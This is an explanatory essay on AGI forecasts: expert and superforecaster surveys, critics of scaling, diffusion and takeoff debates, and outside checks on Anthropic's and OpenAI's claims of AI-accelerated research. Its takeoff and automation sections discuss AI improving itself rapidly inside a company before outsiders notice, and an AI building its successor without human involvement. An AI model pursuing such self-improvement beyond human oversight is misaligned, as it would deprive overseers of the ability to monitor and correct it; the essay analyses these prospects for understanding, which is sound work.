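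How much the recent surprises should change someone's AGI date therefore depends on their reasons for it. A person who expected AGI in 2050 because they thought AI would take until 2030 to master hard mathematics has lost a main reason for the date and should move it earlier. Someone who chose 2050 because they doubt that mathematics scores carry over to ordinary work has much less reason to change it. LEAP's panellists seem to have changed their minds only modestly. The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026 raised their average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a scale of technological importance that goes up to 10. Superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89.

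A reader might apply Todd's correction to the company leaders' forecasts and allow up to three times as long as they say. Hassabis's forecast of two to three years would then become two to nine years, or autumn 2028 to autumn 2035. However, Todd derived the correction from claims about the next six months, and nobody knows whether AGI forecasts are too early by the same factor.

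## Who disagrees, and about which questions?

Serious forecasts of AGI still differ by more than twenty years, partly because people define AGI differently. Much of the remaining gap comes from disagreement about whether present methods are enough to reach AGI, how fast AI will spread through the economy, and how fast AI will improve once it does most AI research. Two people can agree on one of these questions and disagree widely on the others, so it is hard to infer someone's reasons from their forecast date alone.

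### The spread of dates

Sarma and colleagues report that at Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that models would perform at the level of a Nobel laureate across several fields within one to two years. The table lists his forecast with other recent ones.

| Who | When | What they forecast | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State of AI Report | October 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027 |
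| Dario Amodei | January 2026 | Models at Nobel laureate level in several fields | 2027 to early 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | Human-level cognition across a broad range | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | April 2026 | AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | About mid-2029 |
| Metaculus | Late 2026 | A system that passes a list of tests | April 2030 |
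| Eli Lifland | April 2026 | Same as Kokotajlo | About mid-2033 |
| AI Impacts survey of researchers | 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 |
| LEAP superforecasters | Spring 2026 | A majority of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | Same as LEAP superforecasters | 2050, if before 2100 |

The LEAP dates are easy to misread. In its eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. The institute also asked when this would happen if it did, and the median answer was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. So the 2050 date sets aside the 20% chance that no such majority forms this century. Multiplying by 0.8 gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40%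 by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the even-odds date at about 2057. (This is only approximate, because it multiplies medians that may come from different people.)

The experts give AGI about a one in five chance of arriving by 2039, so their forecast of 2050 does not mean they dismiss AGI in the 2030s.

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts made up roughly half of the variation in LEAP's early forecasts, and uncertainty within each expert's own forecast made up roughly the other half. About half of the spread would therefore remain even if the whole panel adopted a single view.

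Metaculus forecasts of when AGI will arrive have moved much further than survey forecasts. According to Sarma and colleagues, the Metaculus median went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. They suspect that forecasting platforms tend to give dates that are too early, because their questions need a target that somebody can verify, and a narrow target is easier to reach than AGI in the broad sense.

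In the best-known survey about scaling itself, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The survey is from a report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), and it gives no dates for AGI. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the survey had 475 participants, 67% of them from academia and 53% from North America.

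That is a large majority against the central claim of the scaling hypothesis. But it doesn't directly conflict with any date in the table, since a respondent could expect AGI in 2030 by some new method. The phrase "current AI approaches" is also vague, because it covers more than language models, and a respondent in early 2025 may or may not have counted reinforcement learning on long tasks as current. Most of the mathematics and software results that would test the claim came later.

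Researchers have also tended to underestimate how fast AI will progress. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, they thought in 2022 that AI would not write simple Python code until about 2027. In 2023 they said 2025, though models could arguably do it already. This is a reason to shift researchers' AGI dates earlier, but the size of their error about Python is a poor guide to how much earlier.

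### What LEAP's 23% measured

LEAP's much-quoted 23% for "rapid" AI progress by 2030 was a forecast of how the panel would vote, not the probability of rapid progress. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the forum writer titotal shows how much a belief about progress can differ from a belief about how the panel will vote.

Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, and that the panel would say "rapid" with 90% probability if it happened and 20% probability if it didn't. The probability that the panel says "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%. The same calculation works for an expected share of votes. If an expert with the same view of the panel's mistakes instead gave 23% as the probability that the panel says "rapid", that expert would believe rapid progress was only about 4% likely.

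Nobody knows how many panellists did this arithmetic. The question was three and a half pages long, and one superforecaster on the panel, David Mathers, admitted misreading it. Some answers are probably plain probabilities of rapid progress and others are not, so the average has no clear meaning.

The institute defended the design by arguing that if panellists forecast a vote, researchers can score them in 2030, whereas people may never agree on which scenario came true. Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, added that its main findings had other support. titotal accepts both points but would also have asked for the direct probability, which seems right, since most readers wanted it.

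*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) separately argues that even the survey's "slow" scenario describes something close to AGI. In that scenario, household robots in some modern homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher by 2030. The reply is that panellists had to pick the best match, so a person who expected less progress would still pick "slow". This answers the logical objection, but an ambitious lowest option could still have made the other two look more normal.

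The 2026 AGI question also depends on a vote, but it asks for a probability, and its definition of AGI is two sentences long.

### Four camps and three cruxes

Sarma and colleagues sort the disagreement into three cruxes, and describe four typical positions by how they answer them. (Language models drafted most of the text of that RAND report, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

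| Position | Are present methods enough? | Spread through the economy | Growth once AI does research | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scaling maximalist | Yes, with incremental improvements | Probably rapid | Faster, because AI speeds up research | Late 2020s to early 2030s |
| Paradigm shift, nearer end | No, but targeted innovations would do | Uncertain | Gradual | Mid-2030s to 2040s |
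| Paradigm shift, sceptical end | No, deep learning has fundamental limits | Not stated | Too early to ask | 2050s or later |
| Economic sceptic | Possibly | Slow | Possibly fast inside the labs | 2040s or later, for economic change |

The scheme helps identify what someone disagrees about, but real people fit it badly. The last date in the table is for economic transformation, and the others are for AGI. Sarma and colleagues give Amodei as the example of the scaling maximalist, who is supposed to think that better algorithms matter little compared with more compute. But the chief science officer of Amodei's company, Anthropic, says that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent gains. The table has no row for the researcher who expects AGI in 2027–28 from a hybrid system rather than scaled language models.

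Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many people hold hybrid views. It is safer to treat the three cruxes as separate questions.

### Is scaling enough?

Both sides expect prediction error and benchmark scores to keep improving, but they disagree about whether the improvement will carry over to tasks unlike anything in training. Sarma and colleagues think the most informative evidence would come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. At spring 2026 rental prices for H100 chips, $10 billion would buy about 7 × 10²⁷ operations, almost five times Vladimir Nesov's guess for Anthropic's next frontier run.

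According to The Decoder, the AAAI panel listed several weaknesses of current systems: long-term planning, continual learning, memory for particular events, causal reasoning and interaction with the real world. Four well-known critics each base their arguments on one or two of these.

In a 2022 paper, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that a system needs a world model, an internal model of how things behave that lets it predict the results of its actions and plan. He thinks a network that produces text one token at a time doesn't get one because text leaves out too much about the physical world. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, learns by observation and predicts an abstract summary of what comes next, so it doesn't have to predict every detail, such as the exact movement of each leaf in a video of a tree.

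The strongest reply is that predicting text well requires some model of what the text is about, just as predicting sums eventually requires arithmetic. Later models support this reply. LeCun's best-known example was that no language model would learn that an object moves with the table it rests on, and this turned out to be wrong within about a year. To get its near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra had to work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them, which is hard to do without predicting the results of actions.

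The part about the physical world still stands, since none of those results came from a robot that learned by watching. A forum essay from November 2025, *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, makes the related point that researchers had not found a way for models to learn from video as well as they learn from text, and that the obstacle was not a shortage of compute. How much this matters depends on the definition of AGI. LEAP's definition covers only non-physical tasks, so a system could meet it and still be very bad at physical tasks such as cooking.

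LeCun expects human-level AI sooner than his reputation as a sceptic suggests. In October 2024 he wrote that it "will take several years if not a decade", and that it could take much longer. He disagrees with Hassabis and Amodei mainly about how to build it.

Gary Marcus disputes that neural networks reason reliably. He thinks they do well near their training data but fail unpredictably away from it, and that they need to work together with systems that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Mirzadeh and others as evidence of this weakness. Mirzadeh and others changed the names and numbers in a standard set of school mathematics problems, and models' scores fell. The scores fell much further when they added a sentence that sounded relevant but wasn't.

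The strong form of Marcus's claim, that models can solve only lightly edited copies of old problems, has failed, because a model has helped prove a conjecture from 1859. His remark that such results were "pure fantasy" has failed too. A weaker form of the claim has held up fairly well. GPT-5 failed a fifth of METR's 25-minute tasks, and Claude Fable 5.2 fell short on most of a set of freelance projects. Marcus could also point out that the proof used Lean, a symbolic system of the kind he recommends. Supporters of scaling would answer that a language model learned to use Lean, and nobody had to build a new kind of AI system around it. The two sides would then be arguing about what "present methods" includes, and they may not disagree much about what the systems can do.

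François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, objects to measuring intelligence by skill. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. On this view, a developer can train a system to have almost any skill with enough data, so skill gained this way is weak evidence of intelligence.

The forum essay puts numbers on this argument. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program, needed 60,000 years of simulated self-play to reach the top league of the video game StarCraft II, after it had already learned from records of human games. By the essay's calculation, even a human professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have played for only 23 years, and so would have learned more than 2,500 times faster. The essay argues that scale probably can't make up the difference, because many kinds of work leave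 too little data. Hardly any recordings of psychotherapy exist, for example, and negotiators don't publish their private talks. The essay also cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that another increase in the scale of reinforcement learning as large as the one developers had already made would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year.

One good reply is that AlphaStar started without the general knowledge a human player brings to the game, whereas a pretrained language model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its input. It is fairer to measure how quickly the model learns after pretraining, and on ARC-AGI-3 it learned quickly. Another good reply is that developers need to do the slow training only once, and can then run as many copies of the model as they have chips for. Ord's figure also assumes that methods stay the same, but the gains of 2026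 came largely from better methods.

The essay's question of why no language model had ever produced a correct new idea in any scientific or academic field is now badly out of date, because models have since resolved many open problems in mathematics. Its point about scarce data still applies. A short game with clear feedback is also much easier to learn quickly than a job that keeps changing for months.

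Supporters of scaling often quote Richard Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, but he has called large language models a dead end. He thinks an intelligent system should have goals and learn continually from the results of its actions. A language model instead learns what people would say, and its parameters stop changing after training.

Reinforcement learning partly answers his objection. A model that writes code, runs the tests and adjusts is learning from consequences, and this kind of training produced much of the progress since 2024. But it happens before release and mostly on tasks that a program can grade. A deployed model can keep notes and read them later, which helps, but it doesn't get better at a job the way a new employee does in the first few months.

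One of the State of AI Report forecasts that Lee lists would test this objection. It is that an agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of real work, without any change of model. Lee expects the forecast to be hard to grade because every company measures failure differently. If an agent did this with notes alone, Sutton's argument would lose most of its practical force. If it needed a method that updates the parameters during use, Sutton could fairly claim to have been right.

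The four critics propose different changes. LeCun wants to change what networks predict, Marcus wants to add symbols, Chollet wants a different measure, and Sutton wants to stop using imitation as the foundation. The 76% in the AAAI survey may also agree on little beyond their answer to that one question.

### How fast would AI spread?

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known argument that AI's effects will be slow. They compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories adopted electric power. A firm that adopts such a technology has to reorganise its work, retrain people and settle who is liable when things go wrong, and a regulator may have to approve the result. A better model doesn't remove any of these steps by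 itself.

Someone can accept this and still expect AGI soon. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be correct.

Others reply that electricity is the wrong comparison, because a sufficiently capable AI might redesign the factory, write the training manual and apply for the permit, none of which an electric motor could do. Competition between companies and between countries would add pressure to let AI do this work. On this view, the historical delays came mostly from human thinking and organising, which AGI could do by definition. This is a serious argument about AGI, but it is weaker for less capable AI, and it doesn't apply to delays caused by law, politics or construction.

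The evidence so far fits both sides. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but signing up is much easier than rebuilding a business around a tool. In an experiment at Boston Consulting Group, consultants with GPT-4 completed more tasks and did them better than those without it when the work was within the model's abilities, but did substantially worse when it was not. Researchers found minimal effects on the Danish labour market up to early 2024. In the usual pattern, which economists call the productivity J-curve, firms spend heavily on reorganising before any gain appears in the statistics.

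The lack of a large effect on GDP so far doesn't show which side is right either. Both sides expect it, Narayanan and Kapoor because they think diffusion is slow and their opponents because AGI isn't here yet. AI companies' revenue is somewhat better evidence for fast diffusion, but it measures what customers spend rather than how much they benefit.

LEAP's tenth survey shows how experts combine the two ideas. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them to forecast deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050, once assuming slow AI progress by 2030 and once assuming rapid progress. These diseases killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. According to the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert forecast 1.65 million deaths if progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. The rapid forecast is more than a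 million deaths lower, but it still leaves a fifth of the 2023 toll two decades after the rapid progress. Presumably the experts were thinking of limits such as clinics, supply chains and budgets.

The disagreement matters outside economics too. Sarma and colleagues cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that past technological revolutions favoured the countries that spread a technology widely, not necessarily the ones that invented it. Someone who agrees with Ding will care less about which company reaches AGI first.

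### How fast would capability grow afterwards?

"Takeoff" is the usual word for the period after AI reaches human level, and people use it for very different speeds. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, and calls decades or centuries slow, months or years moderate, and minutes to days fast. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, measures economic growth instead. In his slow takeoff, world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of 19% a year, while the world economy has usually grown about 3% a year.

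A takeoff that Christiano calls "slow" could be "moderate" for Bostrom, and most other people would see it as the most disruptive economic event in history. In the scenario *AI 2027*, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence within a year. That is moderate on Bostrom's scale, and Sarma and colleagues think it may even be compatible with a gradual takeoff.

People who expect a rapid takeoff argue that AI that does AI research would produce better AI, which would do the research even faster. Much of this could happen inside a company before outsiders noticed. People who expect a gradual takeoff reply that AI will speed up research a little before it speeds it up a lot, and that each stage will have visible effects. Others expect bottlenecks to persist, because algorithmic ideas may get harder to find and experiments need chips and time however clever the researcher is. They think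 superintelligence could arrive a decade or more after AI fully automates research.

Forecasters' dates often imply how long they expect AGI to take once AI can do the coding. Lee reports that in April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder, an AI that can replace the human programmers at an AI company, was mid-2028, and Lifland's was mid-2030. Kokotajlo's median for AGI is about one year after his median for the coder, and Lifland's is about three years after his, though the gap between two medians is only a rough guide to the gap a forecaster expects. Half of the four-year difference between their AGI dates therefore concerns what happens after AI can do the coding.

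The State of AI Report also addresses this crux, forecasting that an autonomous team of AIs will beat human-led research on models, given the same time and compute. Lee worries about who would decide what counts as winning. Most of the relevant evidence is inside the companies.

### Why "labs against outsiders" is too simple

Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of LEAP's forecasts fall far short of lab leaders' claims about imminent superintelligence. The popular picture, in which company bosses predict AGI soon and everyone else is doubtful, is therefore partly right, but it is misleading in several ways.

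People at AI labs disagree with colleagues and with people at other labs. While Meta was spending tens of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure, its chief AI scientist was saying that language models could not reach human-level intelligence. OpenAI's president thinks AGI has arrived, but the head of Google DeepMind disagrees. On the LEAP forecasting panel, people from industry and economists make similar forecasts.

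Some outsiders, such as the investor behind the State of AI Report, expect AGI sooner than Hassabis does. In January 2023 Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong competition record, gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030, according to Hadshar. Superforecasters in a large tournament that ended three months earlier gave it 1%. Their definitions differed, and ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, but neither fact seems enough to explain a thirtyfold gap between two groups of skilled generalists.

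Financial interests don't divide people neatly either. Sarma and colleagues note that the firms with the largest investments often make the boldest claims, so their spending and forecasts support each other but aren't independent evidence. A company may also spend because it fears that a rival will build AGI first, whatever it believes about when AGI will arrive. But some critics of scaling are building alternatives to it, so they also gain if investors believe them.

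### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute paid people well to debate threats to humanity, including AI, at length. Such a debate should shrink the disagreement if it comes mostly from people not having heard each other's arguments.

The tournament ran from June to October and had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and related fields. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first made their own forecasts on 59 questions. Superforecasters and specialists then discussed the questions in separate groups before debating each other. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on this process. The institute offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. Because it could not wait until 2100 to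 reward accuracy on the long-range questions, it also paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive arguments and predicted other participants' forecasts well.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of debate, neither side had materially changed the other's views. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the specialists' final median forecasts were a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction by then, while the superforecasters' were 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

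They also differed on when AGI would arrive. One question was whether Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by a given year. Another listed tests much like those on Metaculus.

| Question | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 9% |
| By 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |
| By 2100 | 74.8% | 87% |
| Median year for passing the list of tests | 2060 | 2046 |

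These figures come from Hadshar's account, and the right-hand column deserves little weight, since only five AI specialists answered the question about Bostrom and nine the one about tests. The wording of the question also affected the forecasts. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance by 2070 of AGI that could fully substitute for human labour, or that had a comparably profound effect, which is lower than the chance they had given of Bostrom's endorsement by 2050.

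The teams' written summaries show that they disagreed partly about scaling. One team attributed early dates for AGI to the growing popularity of the view that it needs no further theoretical breakthroughs. Others answered that deep learning had limits that compute could not overcome. A third team thought the main difference was between people who projected from the last year or two and people who looked back over 75 years of failed predictions about AI. Neither side could settle which of those approaches is better by looking up a fact.

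Participants have suggested more ordinary reasons for the lack of movement. In the discussion under the announcement, some complained that everything took place in written comment threads, and one recalled waiting more than a week for replies. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The specialists were also an unusual sample, since 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI risk is common in that movement. These flaws make the tournament a weak test of whether debate can ever work, but it remains good evidence that putting informed people together for four months is not enough to shift their views.

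The institute now counts 172 questions and has since scored 38 of them. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more.

| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from specialists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
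| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Over all the scored questions, the specialists and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, so the scoring as a whole doesn't support the conclusion that the specialists were better forecasters or that their long-range views deserve more trust. Both groups expected too much of green technology, and the specialists were further off there. They forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters forecast 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Specialists may simply expect more from technology of every kind.

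The most accurate participants did not share a view about the future either. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. This may be because the people most and least worried about AI made similar predictions for 2024, in which case the results for that year could not show which group was more accurate. One comment under the announcement quotes a finding that the two groups had agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-range indicators.

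Events seem to have moved superforecasters more than arguments did. In 2022 the tournament's superforecasters gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by 2050, and in 2026 LEAP's superforecasters gave it roughly a 40% chance by 2047. The people and the definition differ, so the comparison is rough, but the increase is larger than any change in forecasts during the debate.

The next questions resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. If he has, the result will favour the AI specialists over the superforecasters by nine to one. If he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 0.99 to 0.91, which is almost no evidence about which group to believe.

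## Can outsiders check what the labs know?

Outsiders can check only part of what the labs know. Anyone can test a model after its release, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much AI speeds up their own research. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed outside review so far, but Anthropic removed most of the key evidence before publication. Several well-known forecasters have moved their dates for automated AI research to 2027, largely because of that assessment.

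### What companies see first, and what they gain by talking about it

A company has a new model before its customers do, and its staff know how much compute the training took, which methods failed and how much work they give to AI agents. Outsiders have to infer these things from prices, release dates and test scores. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that an unreleased model may already be helping to build its successor while the public record covers only earlier models.

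Data from unreleased models can change the conclusion about how fast a lab is progressing. From public models alone, a reader could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and then continued at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks scores from unreleased models rule out this reading.

People at the companies also have reasons to slant their forecasts. Predicting that AGI is near helps a company raise money and recruit researchers who want to be there when it arrives, and it can support a request to government. Anthropic included its forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 in a policy submission, and Redwood Research knows of no other AI company with an official date. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's assessment appeared while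 Anthropic was preparing what could be the largest initial public offering ever.

Labs also have reasons to understate their progress. A company that admits AI has greatly sped up its research may invite regulation, trigger its own safety commitments or show competitors that a method works. Readers therefore can't correct for the labs' bias just by adding a few years to every date they forecast.

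Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a probability of over 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no human involvement. Although Clark is an insider, he argues for this from public information in *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026), so readers can check the evidence.

### Does investment show what companies believe?

Some people treat investment as better evidence of what executives believe than their statements. They argue that executives wouldn't spend tens of billions of dollars on chips if they didn't believe in AGI. The spending does suggest that executives don't privately expect AI to stall.

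A company's investment is weak evidence that it expects AGI, because a large enough payoff can justify the investment even if the company thinks AGI is very unlikely. Suppose a $10 billion project would return $200 billion if AGI arrived and nothing if it didn't. The project would break even at a 5% chance of AGI. If ordinary customers would pay $8 billion for the same chips whether or not AGI arrived, it would break even at about 1%.

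The argument is also partly circular, since investors supply the money because executives forecast AGI. A better sign of belief is a sacrifice that makes little sense unless powerful AI is near. Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run by at least six weeks comes closer, although it may also help the company with regulators. Even a clear sacrifice would only be evidence that the company believes its forecast, and sincere people have often been wrong about AI.

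### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assesses whether Anthropic's models are improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration is due to AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's methods. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

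METR saw scores for unreleased models but, according to Brinsa, didn't ask to try the models. METR could place the models on a timeline using the date when most Anthropic employees got access to them.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared score growth since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
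| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The main estimate is that Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the old rate. Including all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, which is outside the main estimate's 95% interval. The choice of data therefore affects the result more than statistical error does.

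METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its acceleration look larger than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would be a reason to put more weight on the 1.9. METR also notes that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, and that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. All of its figures concern well-specified tasks that a program or a model can grade.

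METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors mattered more in late 2025. The 80% is a share of the increase in pace, so if the pace had doubled, AI would be responsible for 40% of present progress. METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it might soon.

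Readers can't check the 80% because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny reports that METR saw but couldn't describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this information could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, but the same information is needed to settle the dispute. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an outsider who saw all of it might still disagree.

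Other parts of the process also limit how much anyone should rely on the result. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One METR team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions.

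The headline figure is now easier to check than the 80%, because outsiders can recalculate part of the trend from the index scores Anthropic published in December. METR's attribution to AI remains an expert opinion that nobody outside the company can reproduce.

### Anthropic's risk reports and its twofold threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safety measures the company will take as its models become more capable. It includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises it, Anthropic meets the threshold when it sees or expects two things:

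- overall capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research;
- a plausible case that automated research caused the increase, and not more compute or other inputs.

Anthropic decides whether it has met these conditions, and METR has twice reviewed its reasoning. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR agreed, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It did not think Anthropic's evidence supported the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey with coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before automating all of it.

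The disagreement in August was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Brinsa reports that Anthropic said in its public risk report that the speedup was significant but had not yet reached a factor of 2. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators.

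The uncertainty is too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was therefore accurate as a central estimate but gave readers the wrong impression, and METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic clearly described its own speed too cautiously, whereas critics usually accuse AI companies of hype.

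In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Companies can be liable for misleading statements in such a filing, so this statement deserves more weight than one made in an interview, although Anthropic commits itself to very little by writing "may". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is consistent with Anthropic having crossed it or not.

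### OpenAI's measurements of its own research

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", according to its *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

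OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) followed on 18 November with more detailed figures. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the success rates.

| Research task | March | October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs | | 79% |
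| Writing code that serves models to users | | 25% |

These figures cover work done without human help. They are easier to interpret than "research intern" because someone can compare next year's figures with them. They also show how loosely OpenAI could use the word "intern". A month after OpenAI declared that goal met, its agents still failed on about two thirds of tasks that take a person most of a day. This doesn't contradict the declaration, because the intern works under human direction and OpenAI didn't specify a success rate. But OpenAI chose the definition, took the measurements and announced the result.

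Another weakness of the trend is that researchers choose which tasks to give agents. Suppose monitoring makes up 20% of the tasks, with a 79% success rate, and serving code makes up the rest, with a 25% success rate. The average is 36%. If researchers learn that agents are good at monitoring and raise its share to 60%, the average rises to 57% without any improvement in the agents. The average can also fall without the agents getting worse, if researchers come to trust them and give them harder work. OpenAI reports that its agents are handling increasingly complex tasks, so the improvement is probably real, but the task lengths and the successes are both estimates.

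OpenAI also tracks how much its researchers use agents, how many lines of code they change and how many experiments they run. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. Most of these figures measure activity, and a researcher can run twice as many experiments without learning twice as much. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to rise less than these measures do.

### How much more research comes from eight times as much code?

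Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, the METR researcher who helped to develop the time horizon, tried to work out what this means for research. (Others at METR disagree with his conclusions, and Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.)

Kwa (2026) starts from the fact that researchers also think, read and talk to each other. If they used to spend a share β of their time on code, and now produce M times as much of it, a standard economic formula gives their gain in total output as

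U = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is 2.83. This assumes that AI helps only with code. Kwa found that the result barely changes if code and other work are somewhat better or worse substitutes for each other. But a strict bottleneck doesn't fit the data. If every line of code needed a fixed amount of other work, and that work didn't get faster, researchers could at most have doubled their code.

Code from an AI may be worth less per line than code from a person. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though with wide error margins. Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.8 gives 4.4, and Kwa's more cautious model then gives a gain in research output of between 1.84 and 2.08. Researchers may also be writing programs nobody needs, or coding because it has become fun. Kwa's central guess for the gain is about 2.5.

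Research also needs compute for experiments. Kwa uses a formula suggested by Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of research = (labour)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

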